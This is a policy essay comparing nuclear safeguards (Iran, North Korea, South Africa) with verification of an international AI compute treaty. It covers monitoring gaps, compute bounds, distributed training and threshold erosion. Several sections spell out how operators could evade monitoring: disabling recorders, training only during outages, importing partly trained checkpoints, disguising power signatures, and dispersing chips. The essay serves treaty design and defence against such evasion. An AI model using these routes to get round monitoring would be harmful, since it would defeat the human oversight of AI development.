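Iran has a serious reason to worry about confidentiality. To verify the uranium, inspectors would have to know exactly where it is, and if that information leaked, an attacker could target it. But this doesn't explain why Iran can't give the IAEA a general report on what happened to the material, or why, after more than a year, the agency still doesn't know where the new plant is supposed to be. In November the agency suggested "technical and gradual measures", which might let inspectors start with the least sensitive sites.

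Iranian officials say the country has stopped enriching uranium because of the damage to its plants, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. That may well be true, but the IAEA can't confirm it, and inspectors would know just as little if it were false.

### What re-verification would involve

Re-verification means measuring or inspecting again to set a new baseline. For the uranium, it would begin with Iran providing what Grossi requested after the 2025 war, a special report on its enriched uranium and updated design information on the damaged plants. The two sides would then work out how inspectors could safely reach the material. In late July 2025 the agency reminded Iran that, under its one-month detection goal, verification of the highly enriched uranium was already overdue. By November 2026 it was about 16 months overdue.

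Inspectors would then have to find the containers, check their identities, weigh them and measure the enrichment. This is ordinary work if all the containers are intact, but it could be very difficult if any are not. Suppose inspectors find 380 kg of the uranium enriched to 60%, and Iran says that the other 61 kg escaped when bombs broke the containers. The missing material would hold about 37 kg of uranium-235, or one and a half significant quantities. Inspectors would have to estimate how much was in the rubble, much as they had to estimate the plutonium stuck in the gloveboxes at Tokai-mura. Even if all the other measurements were perfect, this estimate would need to be accurate to within about a third to rule out the loss of a significant quantity to a weapons programme.

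Further enrichment would make the calculation harder but still possible. If Iran had enriched the whole stock to 90%, the product would weigh less than 300 kg, but inspectors could still add up the uranium-235 in the product and the leftover uranium.

In November 2025 the IAEA expected that rebuilding a full picture would be long and difficult, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). Former officials agreed in June 2026, telling Furlong in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verifying Uranium Stocks* that they expected a "heavy slog" and that success would depend on the scale, scope and degree of access. For example, inspectors could establish much less from the containers alone than from the containers, workshops and records together.

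The table sets out which claims a new inspection could settle. The last column is an inference from the IAEA's reports.

| Claim | Just before the strikes of June 2025 | November 2026 | Could a new inspection settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of uranium enriched to 60% | Estimated at 440.9 kg, nearly all of it verified | Unknown | Yes, if inspectors find all of it |
| Its location and form | Known from recent inspections | Unknown | Yes, on the same condition |
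| Centrifuges installed at the three known plants | More than 20,000 | Unknown | Partly, depending on the damage |
| Centrifuges made since February 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | Not by counting alone |
| Contents of the new Isfahan plant | Not yet inspected | Still not inspected | Yes for the present, but perhaps not for the past |

Suppose Iran declares that it made 2,000 spare centrifuges after February 2021 and shows all 2,000 to the inspectors. By counting them, the inspectors can confirm that those 2,000 exist, but not that Iran made no others. If another 500 are in a hidden plant, the inspectors' count is accurate but the declared total is 500 too low.

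Inspectors have also been unable to monitor Iran's production of uranium ore concentrate since 2021, so they can't rule out a supply of raw uranium that they don't know about. Iran could have secretly enriched uranium from such a supply in undeclared centrifuges, without touching the 440.9 kg it already had. There is no public evidence that it did so, but inspectors would have to look for a new stock even if they recovered all of the old one.

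### North Korea and South Africa

*Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, a textbook by Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019), treats North Korea and South Africa as part of the background to the strengthening of safeguards in the 1990s. In both countries, inspectors arrived late and had to work out what had already happened.

North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, less than 100 grams. The IAEA's samples suggested that it had done so more often than it admitted. Inspectors could check this by examining the fuel in its reactor at Yongbyon, which had started operating in 1986, because a fuel rod's radioactivity indicates how long it has been in the reactor. The rods would show about eight years of use if they were the original ones, and less if North Korea had secretly replaced them during a long shutdown in 1989. In that case, the first set might have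 supplied plutonium for bombs.

Inspectors needed to know where in the reactor each rod had been, because rods near the centre burn faster than rods at the edge. They asked to select and set aside a few hundred of the roughly 8,000 rods as the rods came out. North Korea did not allow this, and unloaded the reactor quickly in May and June 1994. Inspectors could still count the rods, and later kept them under seal for years, but they could no longer match the rods to their original positions.

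South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but it admitted to the weapons only in 1993. The IAEA had to establish whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made. The country had made most of it in a pilot plant that closed in 1990.

At first, the amount of uranium-235 that had gone into the plant seemed not to match the amount that had come out. South Africa gave inspectors access to former weapons sites, to people who had worked on the programme and to the plant's daily operating records. The IAEA used these to reconstruct how the plant had run, and concluded that the amount it could have produced was consistent with the amount declared. South Africa had destroyed many of its documents on weapon design, but those mattered less for this calculation than the operating records.

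This result still didn't prove that nothing was missing. The inspectors reported finding no sign of missing material, but small errors in each year's figures can add up over a decade or more of operation. The government also wanted the inspectors to succeed. Logs from a less cooperative government would have been weaker evidence, because the people who might have diverted the uranium could also have rewritten the logs.

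Inspectors can therefore often measure stocks again after a gap, if they can find them, but they can reconstruct a history only from records and physical traces that survived the gap. Measurements of stocks and evidence of their history are much stronger together. In South Africa, inspectors could compare the logs with the remaining uranium. In North Korea, the rods might have exposed a false account of the reactor's past, but unloading them spoiled that evidence.

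For Iran's centrifuges, inspectors could try something similar with carbon fibre, which Iran uses to make rotor tubes. If they knew how much fibre Iran had obtained and how much was left, they could calculate the largest number of rotors it might have made. But the IAEA reported in September 2022 that Iran had been using carbon fibre that had never been under continuous surveillance, and that the agency could not confirm how much. Inspectors would first have to reconstruct the fibre's history, probably from purchase records held by Iran and its suppliers.

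## What could still be claimed after a gap in AI monitoring?

After an access gap, an AI inspectorate, much like the inspectors in Iran, could check some things again but not others. It could recount the chips in a few days, but it couldn't observe a computation that had already finished or rule out that someone had copied a model.

Suppose the recorders at the invented data centre fail on 3 March and inspectors return on 13 March. What they could still say about those ten days depends on the kind of claim:

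| Kind of claim | Example | What inspectors could do after the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | The hall contains 100,000 chips | Count again |
| Integrity | Nobody has altered the chips, cables or recorders | Re-inspect some of them |
| History | The chips spent early March serving customers | Use protected logs and saved checkpoints, if any survive |
| Absence | No undeclared run took place, and no copy of the weights left | Nothing at the site would settle it |

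No published AI proposal appears to sort claims in this way. The sorting is an inference from what nuclear inspectors could and couldn't recover.

A full count on 13 March wouldn't make a hidden run less likely, because an operator can carry one out without moving chips.

Checking that equipment hasn't been tampered with is harder than counting it. Inspectors could examine cables, passive seals and glass splitters, because these contain no electronics. Processors are harder to examine. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip design by altering only the trace chemicals in the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. An operator left alone in the building for ten days could swap such a chip into a recorder, so inspectors would do better to replace their recorders than to examine them. They couldn't replace 100,000 AI chips, so they would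 have to test a sample.

After a gap in monitoring, what inspectors can still rule out depends on how long the activity would take. Copying a model's weights takes minutes, so if the network recorders were off for even an hour, inspectors could no longer say that no one had copied the weights out. Training takes much longer, so they might still be able to rule out a complete training run after a gap of ten days.

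### How much computing fits into a gap?

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's computing with the same formula that inspectors would use to estimate a site's total. After a gap, inspectors don't know how hard the chips worked or for how long. They can still calculate an upper limit by assuming that every chip ran at full speed throughout:

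computing possible in a gap = number of chips × peak speed × length of the gap

For the invented site, this gives:

| Length of gap | FLOP at 40% of peak | FLOP at peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| 10 days | 3.5 × 10^25 | 8.6 × 10^25 |
| 12 days | 4.1 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^26 |
| 29 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

At peak speed, the site would reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in just under 12 days instead of the usual 29. So even with no record of what the chips did during a ten-day gap, inspectors could say that these chips alone had not completed a forbidden run from scratch.

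Real training never reaches peak speed, so it would take longer than 12 days to reach the threshold. But peak speed also depends on the precision of the numbers used. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues rates an H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which is almost exactly the speed in the example. The draft also counts operations in whatever format the chip uses, if that gives a higher total. A chip that runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers would reach the threshold in less than six days, so inspectors could no longer rule out such a run after a ten-day gap. The parties would have to agree on the counting rule when they set the threshold.

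Computing that was already unexplained before the gap shortens the limit. If inspectors had failed to account for 10^25 FLOP in earlier months, the 29 days would fall to about 26, and the 12 days to a little over 10.

Short gaps also add up. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that pausing a training run only delays it, provided the operator saves the complete state. Training then continues as if it had never stopped, apart from chance differences in the order of the data. An operator could therefore train only during outages. Four three-day outages would allow as much computing as one twelve-day outage, so inspectors would have to apply the formula to the total length of the outages.

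### Extra chips and imported checkpoints

The formula covers a known group of chips, and the conclusion about a forbidden run assumes that training started from scratch. An operator could get around either condition.

In ten days at peak speed, 100,000 chips would fall short of the threshold, but 120,000 would pass it. Developers can pool chips across several sites, so the extra 20,000 could be in another building, where a recount of the hall wouldn't find them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

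A partly trained model is a bigger problem, because an operator can prepare it on hidden chips long before the outage. In 100 days, 20,000 hidden chips running at 40% of peak would perform about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The operator could then bring the checkpoint into the declared data centre and finish the run there in nine days, without running the chips any faster than usual. The network gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues wouldn't prevent this even when working, since it limits what an operator can secretly send out but not what comes in. A working gateway would at least hash the incoming data, which inspectors could ask about later, but there would be no hash of data brought in during an outage.

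So inspectors would have to say that their claim about the ten days holds only if no other chips took part and no partly trained model arrived from elsewhere. The value of that claim would then depend on the search for hidden chips. If half a million chips were missing from the inventory, they could pass the threshold by themselves within days, and what had happened at one declared site would hardly matter.

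### Filling the gap

The table lists several ways inspectors could respond to an outage, with the main cost of each and the most likely way for it to fail. The shutdown cost assumes $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates.

| Response | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed recorders that inspectors read later | Storage, batteries and protection | The state withholds or destroys the recordings |
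| Independent power and network records | Meters and gateways on every line | The operator disguises its work, or the recorders fail too |
| Replay of the missing period | Saved checkpoints and computers both sides trust | The developer writes a false record afterwards |
| Chips off during the outage | About $4.8 million a day | A rival causes outages on purpose |
| Fresh baseline with a stated uncertainty | Recounts, new recorders and memory wipes | The gap itself stays unexplained |

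Sealed recorders that keep working when their connection fails are the cheapest protection. A power meter that stores two readings a second would produce only about 20 megabytes a month. Cankaya raises the possibility of recorders signing a running summary of all their hashes, so that the operator couldn't drop hashes before they reach the inspectors. The state could still refuse to hand over the recordings, as Iran did.

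The operator's own records also have to survive until inspectors ask for them. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators might protect customers' privacy by keeping data for only a few days when inspectors find no discrepancies. An inspector who learned of an outage two weeks later might then find that the operator had legitimately deleted everything from that period. An agreement could require operators to stop deleting data as soon as a recorder fails. This would be cheap, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing users' data costs around 0.01% as much as processing it. They also suggest that large customers could keep their own logs, which would give inspectors an account of the missing days that didn't come from the operator.

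**Power records.** In most large training runs, all the chips finish each step together, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to follow this rhythm as it drifts, and tests it on simulated readings from a data centre whose operator had declared only inference. With a meter taking at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of the training runs that the operator did not try to hide, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

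They also tried eight ways of hiding a run, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. At its strongest, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases. In small-scale tests, the operator of a disguised run also needed 93–267% more computing to get equally good results. If large runs behaved the same way, a disguised run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model about as good as an undisguised run of 2.7 × 10^25 to 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

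A recovered power record could be very useful after a gap. If inspectors think there is a 10% chance that the operator trained a model during a one-day outage, a record that shows no sign of training lowers that chance to about 1.4%, even assuming the operator would have used the best disguise. But the results come from simulations, and a site with permission to train would show the rhythm of training in its power use anyway. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also warns that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

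**Network records.** Under Cankaya's scheme, an operator who can't produce the data behind a hash fails the check outright. This rule works well for lost files but not when the recorder was off, because inspectors then have no hash to ask about. An operator with something to hide would rather disable the recorder than lose the data, so an agreement would have to treat a missing hash at least as seriously as a missing file.

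**Replay.** Re-running parts of the operator's declared work can reduce the amount of unexplained computing. Suppose the operator says that the site spent the ten days on a permitted training run at 40% of peak, and the re-run segments support this. That accounts for 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP out of a possible 8.6 × 10^25, and leaves 5.2 × 10^25 unexplained. If inspectors accept that training can't use more than half of peak speed, the unexplained amount falls to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

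The record would have to match hashes that inspectors received just before and just after the outage. Otherwise the developer could have invented the record later, or done the work at some other time. Even a genuine record wouldn't show where the training took place, since the developer could have done the permitted run on hidden chips.

**Turning the chips off.** Of these responses, only shutting down the chips prevents unexplained computing. Where verification can't provide assurance, Koopmanschap and Barten would have the operator power off the hardware while inspectors continuously check that it stays off. The commentary in If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII* says that remote monitoring can't be trusted with current technology, and that chips would probably have to be monitored continuously on site or stay off until better technology exists.

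A shutdown also lets inspectors use seals, which work for nuclear material but can't be applied to a computation. They could seal a circuit breaker open, then check the electricity company's meter to confirm that the power is off. The invented site draws about 140 megawatts when busy, so a reading of 2 megawatts would mean that no more than about 1,400 chips were running, unless the site had its own generators. A training run could resume after the shutdown, but in the meantime the company would lose money and its customers would lose their service.

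After the outage, inspectors could set a new baseline by recounting the chips, installing new recorders, hashing every declared model and wiping the machines' memory so that nobody could resume a hidden run from a checkpoint left there. They would also need to estimate how much computation a hidden run might already have used. If they can't account for any of the ten days, that estimate is 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, because the operator may have saved a checkpoint somewhere else. The site would then need only four more days at its usual speed to reach the threshold, instead of 29. Returning to the old monthly inspections would therefore mean assuming that the operator hadn't used the outage for a hidden run.

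The best combination is probably sealed recorders with their own power supply and a rule that the chips stop if all the recorders fail. Replay and fresh baselines help repair the record after a gap, but they rely much more on what the operator chooses to show.

### How to word the conclusion

"Inspectors found no evidence of a violation" would be a poor sentence to publish after a gap. It would be true if they had excellent records of an honest site, and equally true if they had no records at all. A useful statement would say what inspectors checked, which dates they couldn't cover, how large a violation could have fitted into the gap and what they had to assume. For the invented site, it might read:

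> On 13 March, inspectors confirmed the number of chips by checking a random sample. They have no record of the site's computing from 3 to 13 March. In that time, its chips could have performed at most 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. This assumes no other chips took part and no partly trained model arrived from elsewhere. Inspectors cannot say what the chips computed or whether copies of any model left the site.

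This wording makes no accusation. It also keeps the recount separate from the history, so a newspaper couldn't easily turn "all chips present" into "site compliant".

Opponents of the agreement would quote a published upper limit as though the operator had actually done that much computing. Daley expects them to treat every hypothetical evasion as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. He proposes stating the remaining uncertainty openly and having the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach, which makes it harder to change the standard after an awkward result. If the parties had already accepted that an unexplained 10^25 FLOP was tolerable and 10^26 was not, the statement about March would lead to an agreed response instead of an argument about what the number means.

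### Who has to prove what?

*Verification for International AI Governance* describes cooperative verification as one state trying to demonstrate that it is following an agreement while another examines all the available information. The inspected state therefore has to persuade the other, but an honest operator whose recorders burned in a fire can't prove that its chips were idle. Presuming a forbidden run after every gap would punish honest operators for accidents. But if inspectors always had to prove that a run had taken place, an operator that broke the agreement could best protect itself by destroying its records.

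The draft by Scher and colleagues requires the parties to assume that any unauthorised AI development that breaks its training limits was aimed at superintelligence. This presumption wouldn't help after a gap in monitoring, because inspectors would still have to show that the development happened, and they can't do that without records.

A fairer rule would treat the duty to keep records separately from the training limit. Operators control their buildings and can install spare equipment, so it is reasonable to make them explain any loss of records and to count an unexplained loss as a violation in itself. Inspectors could then leave open whether a forbidden run took place. Baker and colleagues support part of this, noting that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation and that the parties could presume it indicates a substantive one, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

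The penalty for missing records would have to be large enough to deter cheating. A government that badly wanted a banned model would accept a reprimand for poor record-keeping, and might willingly pay $48 million for a ten-day shutdown. The penalty should therefore grow with the amount of computing that could have been done during the gap. An unexplained hour might lead to a few questions, while twelve unexplained days should bring a penalty nearly as severe as the one for a proven violation.

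### Accidents and deliberate outages

Data centre equipment often fails. Using figures from Meta's training of Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours that a chip runs. At that rate, the invented site would have about 48 failures a day. Nobody has a comparable figure for treaty recorders, because no treaty has used them.

Cankaya argues that the threat of detection no longer deters cheating if operators can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but that the agreement soon collapses if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to test the equipment first, so that they know what ordinary faults look like, and to agree on a procedure that reliably ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. Cankaya doesn't specify the details of that procedure.

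Statistics could help identify a suspicious pattern of failures. If tests showed that recorders at a site normally fail about twice a year, six or more failures would happen by chance in about 1.7% of years. That would justify a closer look, though with 50 sites inspectors should expect this at about one of them each year. Statistics wouldn't identify an operator who arranged one well-timed fault, and a competent saboteur would make the fault look ordinary. A procedure therefore shouldn't require inspectors to establish whether a failure was deliberate.

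A yearly allowance would make it unnecessary to decide whether an outage was deliberate. For example, the agreement could permit each site up to 10^25 FLOP of possible computing during outages, a tenth of the threshold. The invented site would use this up in 28 hours at peak speed, and after that its chips would have to stop whenever the recorders did. An operator who faked an outage would gain very little, while an honest one would have time to fix most faults and a good reason to buy reliable equipment. A recorder that works 98% of the time is off for 175 hours a year, but two that fail independently are both off for only about 3.5 hours. This allowance depends on accepting either recorder's evidence alone. Bean and colleagues similarly want to avoid losing all confidence when one of two devices fails. The allowance would also have to be far smaller under a strict treaty, because the site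 could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours at peak speed.

If a data centre shuts down automatically when monitoring fails, a rival government could force a shutdown by cutting power to the recorders or interfering with them remotely. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. But the chips could then keep running while governments argued over whether to approve a shutdown. Keeping inspectors at the largest sites with spare recorders would ease the problem, since the inspectors could restore monitoring within hours. Scher and Thiergart make the general point that more physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

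Automatic inspections carry less risk. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, proposes a new organisation in which unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection, so no state would have to accuse another. It proposes this because states have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector. A recorder failure could also trigger an inspection.

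Inspectors could then increase their efforts in steps. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission, and then checking more chips, workloads and employees at the site in question. If that didn't settle the matter, inspectors could ask for more intrusive access, demand a pause or impose part of a penalty. Partial penalties would deter a state from building up a large violation out of many ambiguous ones. The extra inspections would also burden operators, giving them another reason to prevent outages.

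Honest operators may still be reluctant to report every fault. Daley points out that a record of outages can reveal how reliable a country's computing is, which a military rival would like to know. Inspectors could limit what rivals learn by publishing only the total allowance each country had used.

### If a state withdraws

A withdrawal would create an access gap with no planned end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving. This period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the new one was ready. Four months would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of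 notice periods in 86 agreements.

But if the departing state stopped monitoring on the day it gave notice, the invented data centre could complete four runs of 10^26 FLOP at its usual speed in the four months before the withdrawal took effect. An agreement would need to keep recorders running until that date and specify who keeps the hashes and recordings afterwards. Finke doesn't address what should happen if other members consider a withdrawal illegitimate, which is how the United Nations regards North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

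No published AI proposal appears to deal with the whole sequence of a lost record, a disputed explanation and a return to monitoring. Existing drafts cover parts of it, such as powering off chips that inspectors can't verify, but not how long an outage may last, how to set a new baseline or what happens to sealed records when a state leaves. A state that came back after two years could have used its 100,000 chips to complete about 25 runs above the threshold, even at 40% of peak. Calculating an upper limit would then be pointless, and inspectors would have to start again from whatever chips and models the state declared.

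## Do the differences between uranium and AI defeat the comparison?

Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2040 as in 1980, but a given amount of computing trains a better model each year, and developers can go on improving a model after training it. They can also spread a training run over many buildings, and they have secrets that inspectors aren't allowed to see. Some differences have already ruled out certain claims. Computing leaves no stock to weigh, people can copy a model's weights, and a warning may come only after the model is finished. The remaining differences weaken the comparison to varying degrees.

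### Thresholds that go out of date

The computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls as developers find better methods and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that it falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wrote the draft treaty with the 10^24 limit, has published a higher estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computing that any model has used to reach a given test score, and finds that it halves about every two months.

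These estimates are uncertain because developers often don't publish how much computing they used, and models soon do so well on each test that it stops being useful for comparison. Epoch AI cites a critic who argues that one of its author's earlier estimates may have been up to nine times too high.

Suppose 10^26 FLOP is the right threshold on the day states sign the hypothetical agreement. The table shows how much computing it would take to produce an equally capable model at later dates, and when the 100,000 chips could do that much in less than the 14 days governments were assumed to need to respond.

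| Yearly fall in computing needed | Equivalent of 10^26 after two years | Time on 100,000 chips | Run becomes shorter than 14 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7 days | 13 months |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 7 hours | 4 months |
| 50 times | 4 × 10^22 | 17 minutes | 2 months |

The threshold could be revised, as Baker suggested in 2023, though the EU's experience shows that this can be hard even for a body with the power to do it. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP without a new law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, while experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision that would also let developers contest their classification. In April 2026, *AI model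 providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had still not committed to a change.

France and Germany were asking for a higher threshold, but the threshold needs to fall as better methods reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model. The largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says they have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. More companies therefore cross any fixed threshold each year and ask for a higher one. An agreement could deal with this by lowering its threshold automatically unless all the parties voted to keep it.

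But a lower threshold is harder to verify, because the same accounting error is a larger share of it. If the tenfold yearly fall continued for four and a half years, one of the example's chips could do the equivalent of the original 10^26 run in 100 days, and trying to verify the threshold by counting chips would be hopeless.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run. At 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress may have reduced the computing needed by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field. This does not mean that small hidden clusters would benefit less from new methods. One of the example's chips performs 10^16 FLOP in 25 seconds, so any training run that inspectors would care about is far larger.

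An agreement would have to restrict research to slow the fall itself. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests tracking AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Few people can advance the most capable models, so a government might struggle to recruit them in secret. However, researchers can move abroad, states may refuse access to classified programmes, and interviews would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

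Better methods don't defeat the approach, but adjusting its settings isn't enough to keep up with them. Unless an agreement limits research, the right threshold might be too low to verify after only a few years.

### Gaining ability without a large training run

Developers can also improve a model through post-training, which is further training after the first large run. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less computing to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into post-training a smaller model. An agreement can at least count post-training, and the draft by Scher and colleagues sets a separate limit for it.

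Computing at the time of use is harder to limit. A model allowed to work for longer can reason in more steps, check its answers and try again. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the effect on cybersecurity tasks. It estimated that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of skilled human work to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. In separate tests of simulated cyberattacks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

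Inspectors could not notice one such task. If a model uses 100 billion weights for each token, at two operations per weight, 50 million tokens take about 10^19 FLOP. That is a ten-millionth of the agreement's threshold, and one of the example's chips could do it in seven hours.

The best reply is that extra computing at the time of use makes up for only part of the missing training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models on a test of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,000, a ratio of about 14. (The paper gives the ratio as 25, which doesn't fit these figures, but both numbers are within the range that earlier researchers had estimated.) Performance eventually levelled off as models used more tokens,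 and models with more training did better at any given number of tokens.

*Beyond Training* suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model did enough computation when used. At Ruiloba Portilla's rates, this hundredfold reduction in training would take roughly 200 to 600 times as many tokens, if the model didn't reach its limit first. A hundredfold reduction is therefore possible in principle but has much less support than a tenfold one.

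Running 100,000 of those 50-million-token tasks a day would take about 29,000 of the example's chips, and inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding that many. Barnett similarly argues that dangerous amounts of use may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. The need for so many chips would help inspectors if the danger came from thousands of copies of a model doing research, but not if it came from one well-chosen cyberattack.

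A developer could also have a model work for a long time on difficult problems and train a successor of the same size on the results. Ruiloba Portilla finds this more worrying than heavy use alone. By one median estimate, the cost of running a standard set of tests falls 73-fold a year, so good training data like this is becoming very cheap. Nobody can tell from the public data whether companies are repeating this process with each new model.

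This objection limits the method considerably. Inspectors who verify every chip and every training run can say that nobody completed a run above the threshold, but not that nobody has a model with a particular ability. To support the second claim, they would have to test models with large token limits. If an agreement covered heavy use of finished models, inspectors could no longer exclude chips with slow outside connections from their count, because those chips are well suited to such use.

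### Training over the internet

The chips in a training run have to keep exchanging their adjustments to the weights, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. Over ordinary home internet connections, the usual method would take about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Researchers avoid this delay by letting each site train alone for many steps and then share only the largest changes, in compressed form.

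*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using these techniques to train a model with 72 billion weights over the internet, with participants free to join and leave. Each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in the conventional way on nearly twice as much data. In each round, a participant trained for 30 steps and then uploaded its changes, compressed more than 146-fold. Based on the paper's settings, each upload would be about two gigabytes, roughly the size of a film, so an internet provider would struggle to recognise it as part of a training run.

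The usual estimate of the computing in a training run is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. The table gives this estimate for two recent runs and compares them with the largest run known to Epoch AI.

| Run | Hardware | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B, described in *Agora* (2026) | 330 contributors' machines over 40 days, mostly with consumer chips | 2.6 × 10^22 |
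| Covenant-72B | Groups of at least eight data-centre chips | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Grok 4 | Conventional data centre | 5 × 10^26 |

Larger attempts are under way. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes an early run with 100 billion weights that reached about 65% of the speed of a comparable data centre, though this is the company's own account of its product.

Training runs over the internet are thus about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs. Epoch AI estimated that they were growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs, but doubted that they would catch up this decade because volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest active network it found could perform 10^24 FLOP in 13 days but would need three and a half years to perform 10^26.

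That is much less reassuring about governments than about volunteers. A state evading an agreement would only need to pass the threshold, not catch up with the frontier, and it could buy its own chips. Suppose it hid 100,000 chips in 100 buildings. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If that loss recurred with every further eightfold increase, the state would need 71 days to match a 10^26 run that would take 29 days at a single site. Each building would hold only 1,000 chips, so satellites would probably miss all 100 buildings.

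*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports Milton Mueller's objection that AI is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control over computing infrastructure. The paper calls this the strongest sceptical position and accepts that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It also cites doubts that slow connections are an effective safeguard, since researchers can now train large models with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

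In reply, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of looking for data centres. The state in the example still has to obtain 100,000 chips without anyone noticing, and dividing them among 100 buildings doesn't make that easier. Barnett adds that an agreement could lower the size at which a cluster must be declared, or limit the memory of unmonitored clusters so that they couldn't hold a large model.

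This works for the kind of chips in Covenant-72B but not for consumer chips, which people own in enormous numbers for playing games. The Pluralis run, at 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, was already above the reporting threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. An open project with hundreds of volunteers would be easy to find, since it has to advertise for them, but a rule that any few hundred hobbyists could break would be very hard to enforce. Inspectors therefore can't verify a threshold so low that people could reach it through distributed training on hardware nobody counts. Above that level, distributed training makes verification depend more on the chip inventory and much less on satellites.

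### Can inspectors verify without spying?

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation of why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises it, states need enough access to judge whether a rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses they could exploit in a war against the rival. The problem is worst when states can't judge compliance from outside and inspectors have to enter sites where permitted and forbidden work go on together.

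Missile silos are relatively easy to verify because they are large, fixed in place and distinctive. Biotechnology is hard to verify because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI between the two. A large data centre is easy to see, but it may serve paying customers, a company's research and an intelligence agency at once. An inspector who checked how its chips were connected and how busy they were could also learn how quickly the state could mobilise computing in a crisis.

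Daley claims that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because an AI system that is good at finding hidden training runs in monitoring data will also be good at finding military secrets in it, including in old data that the inspectors have kept.

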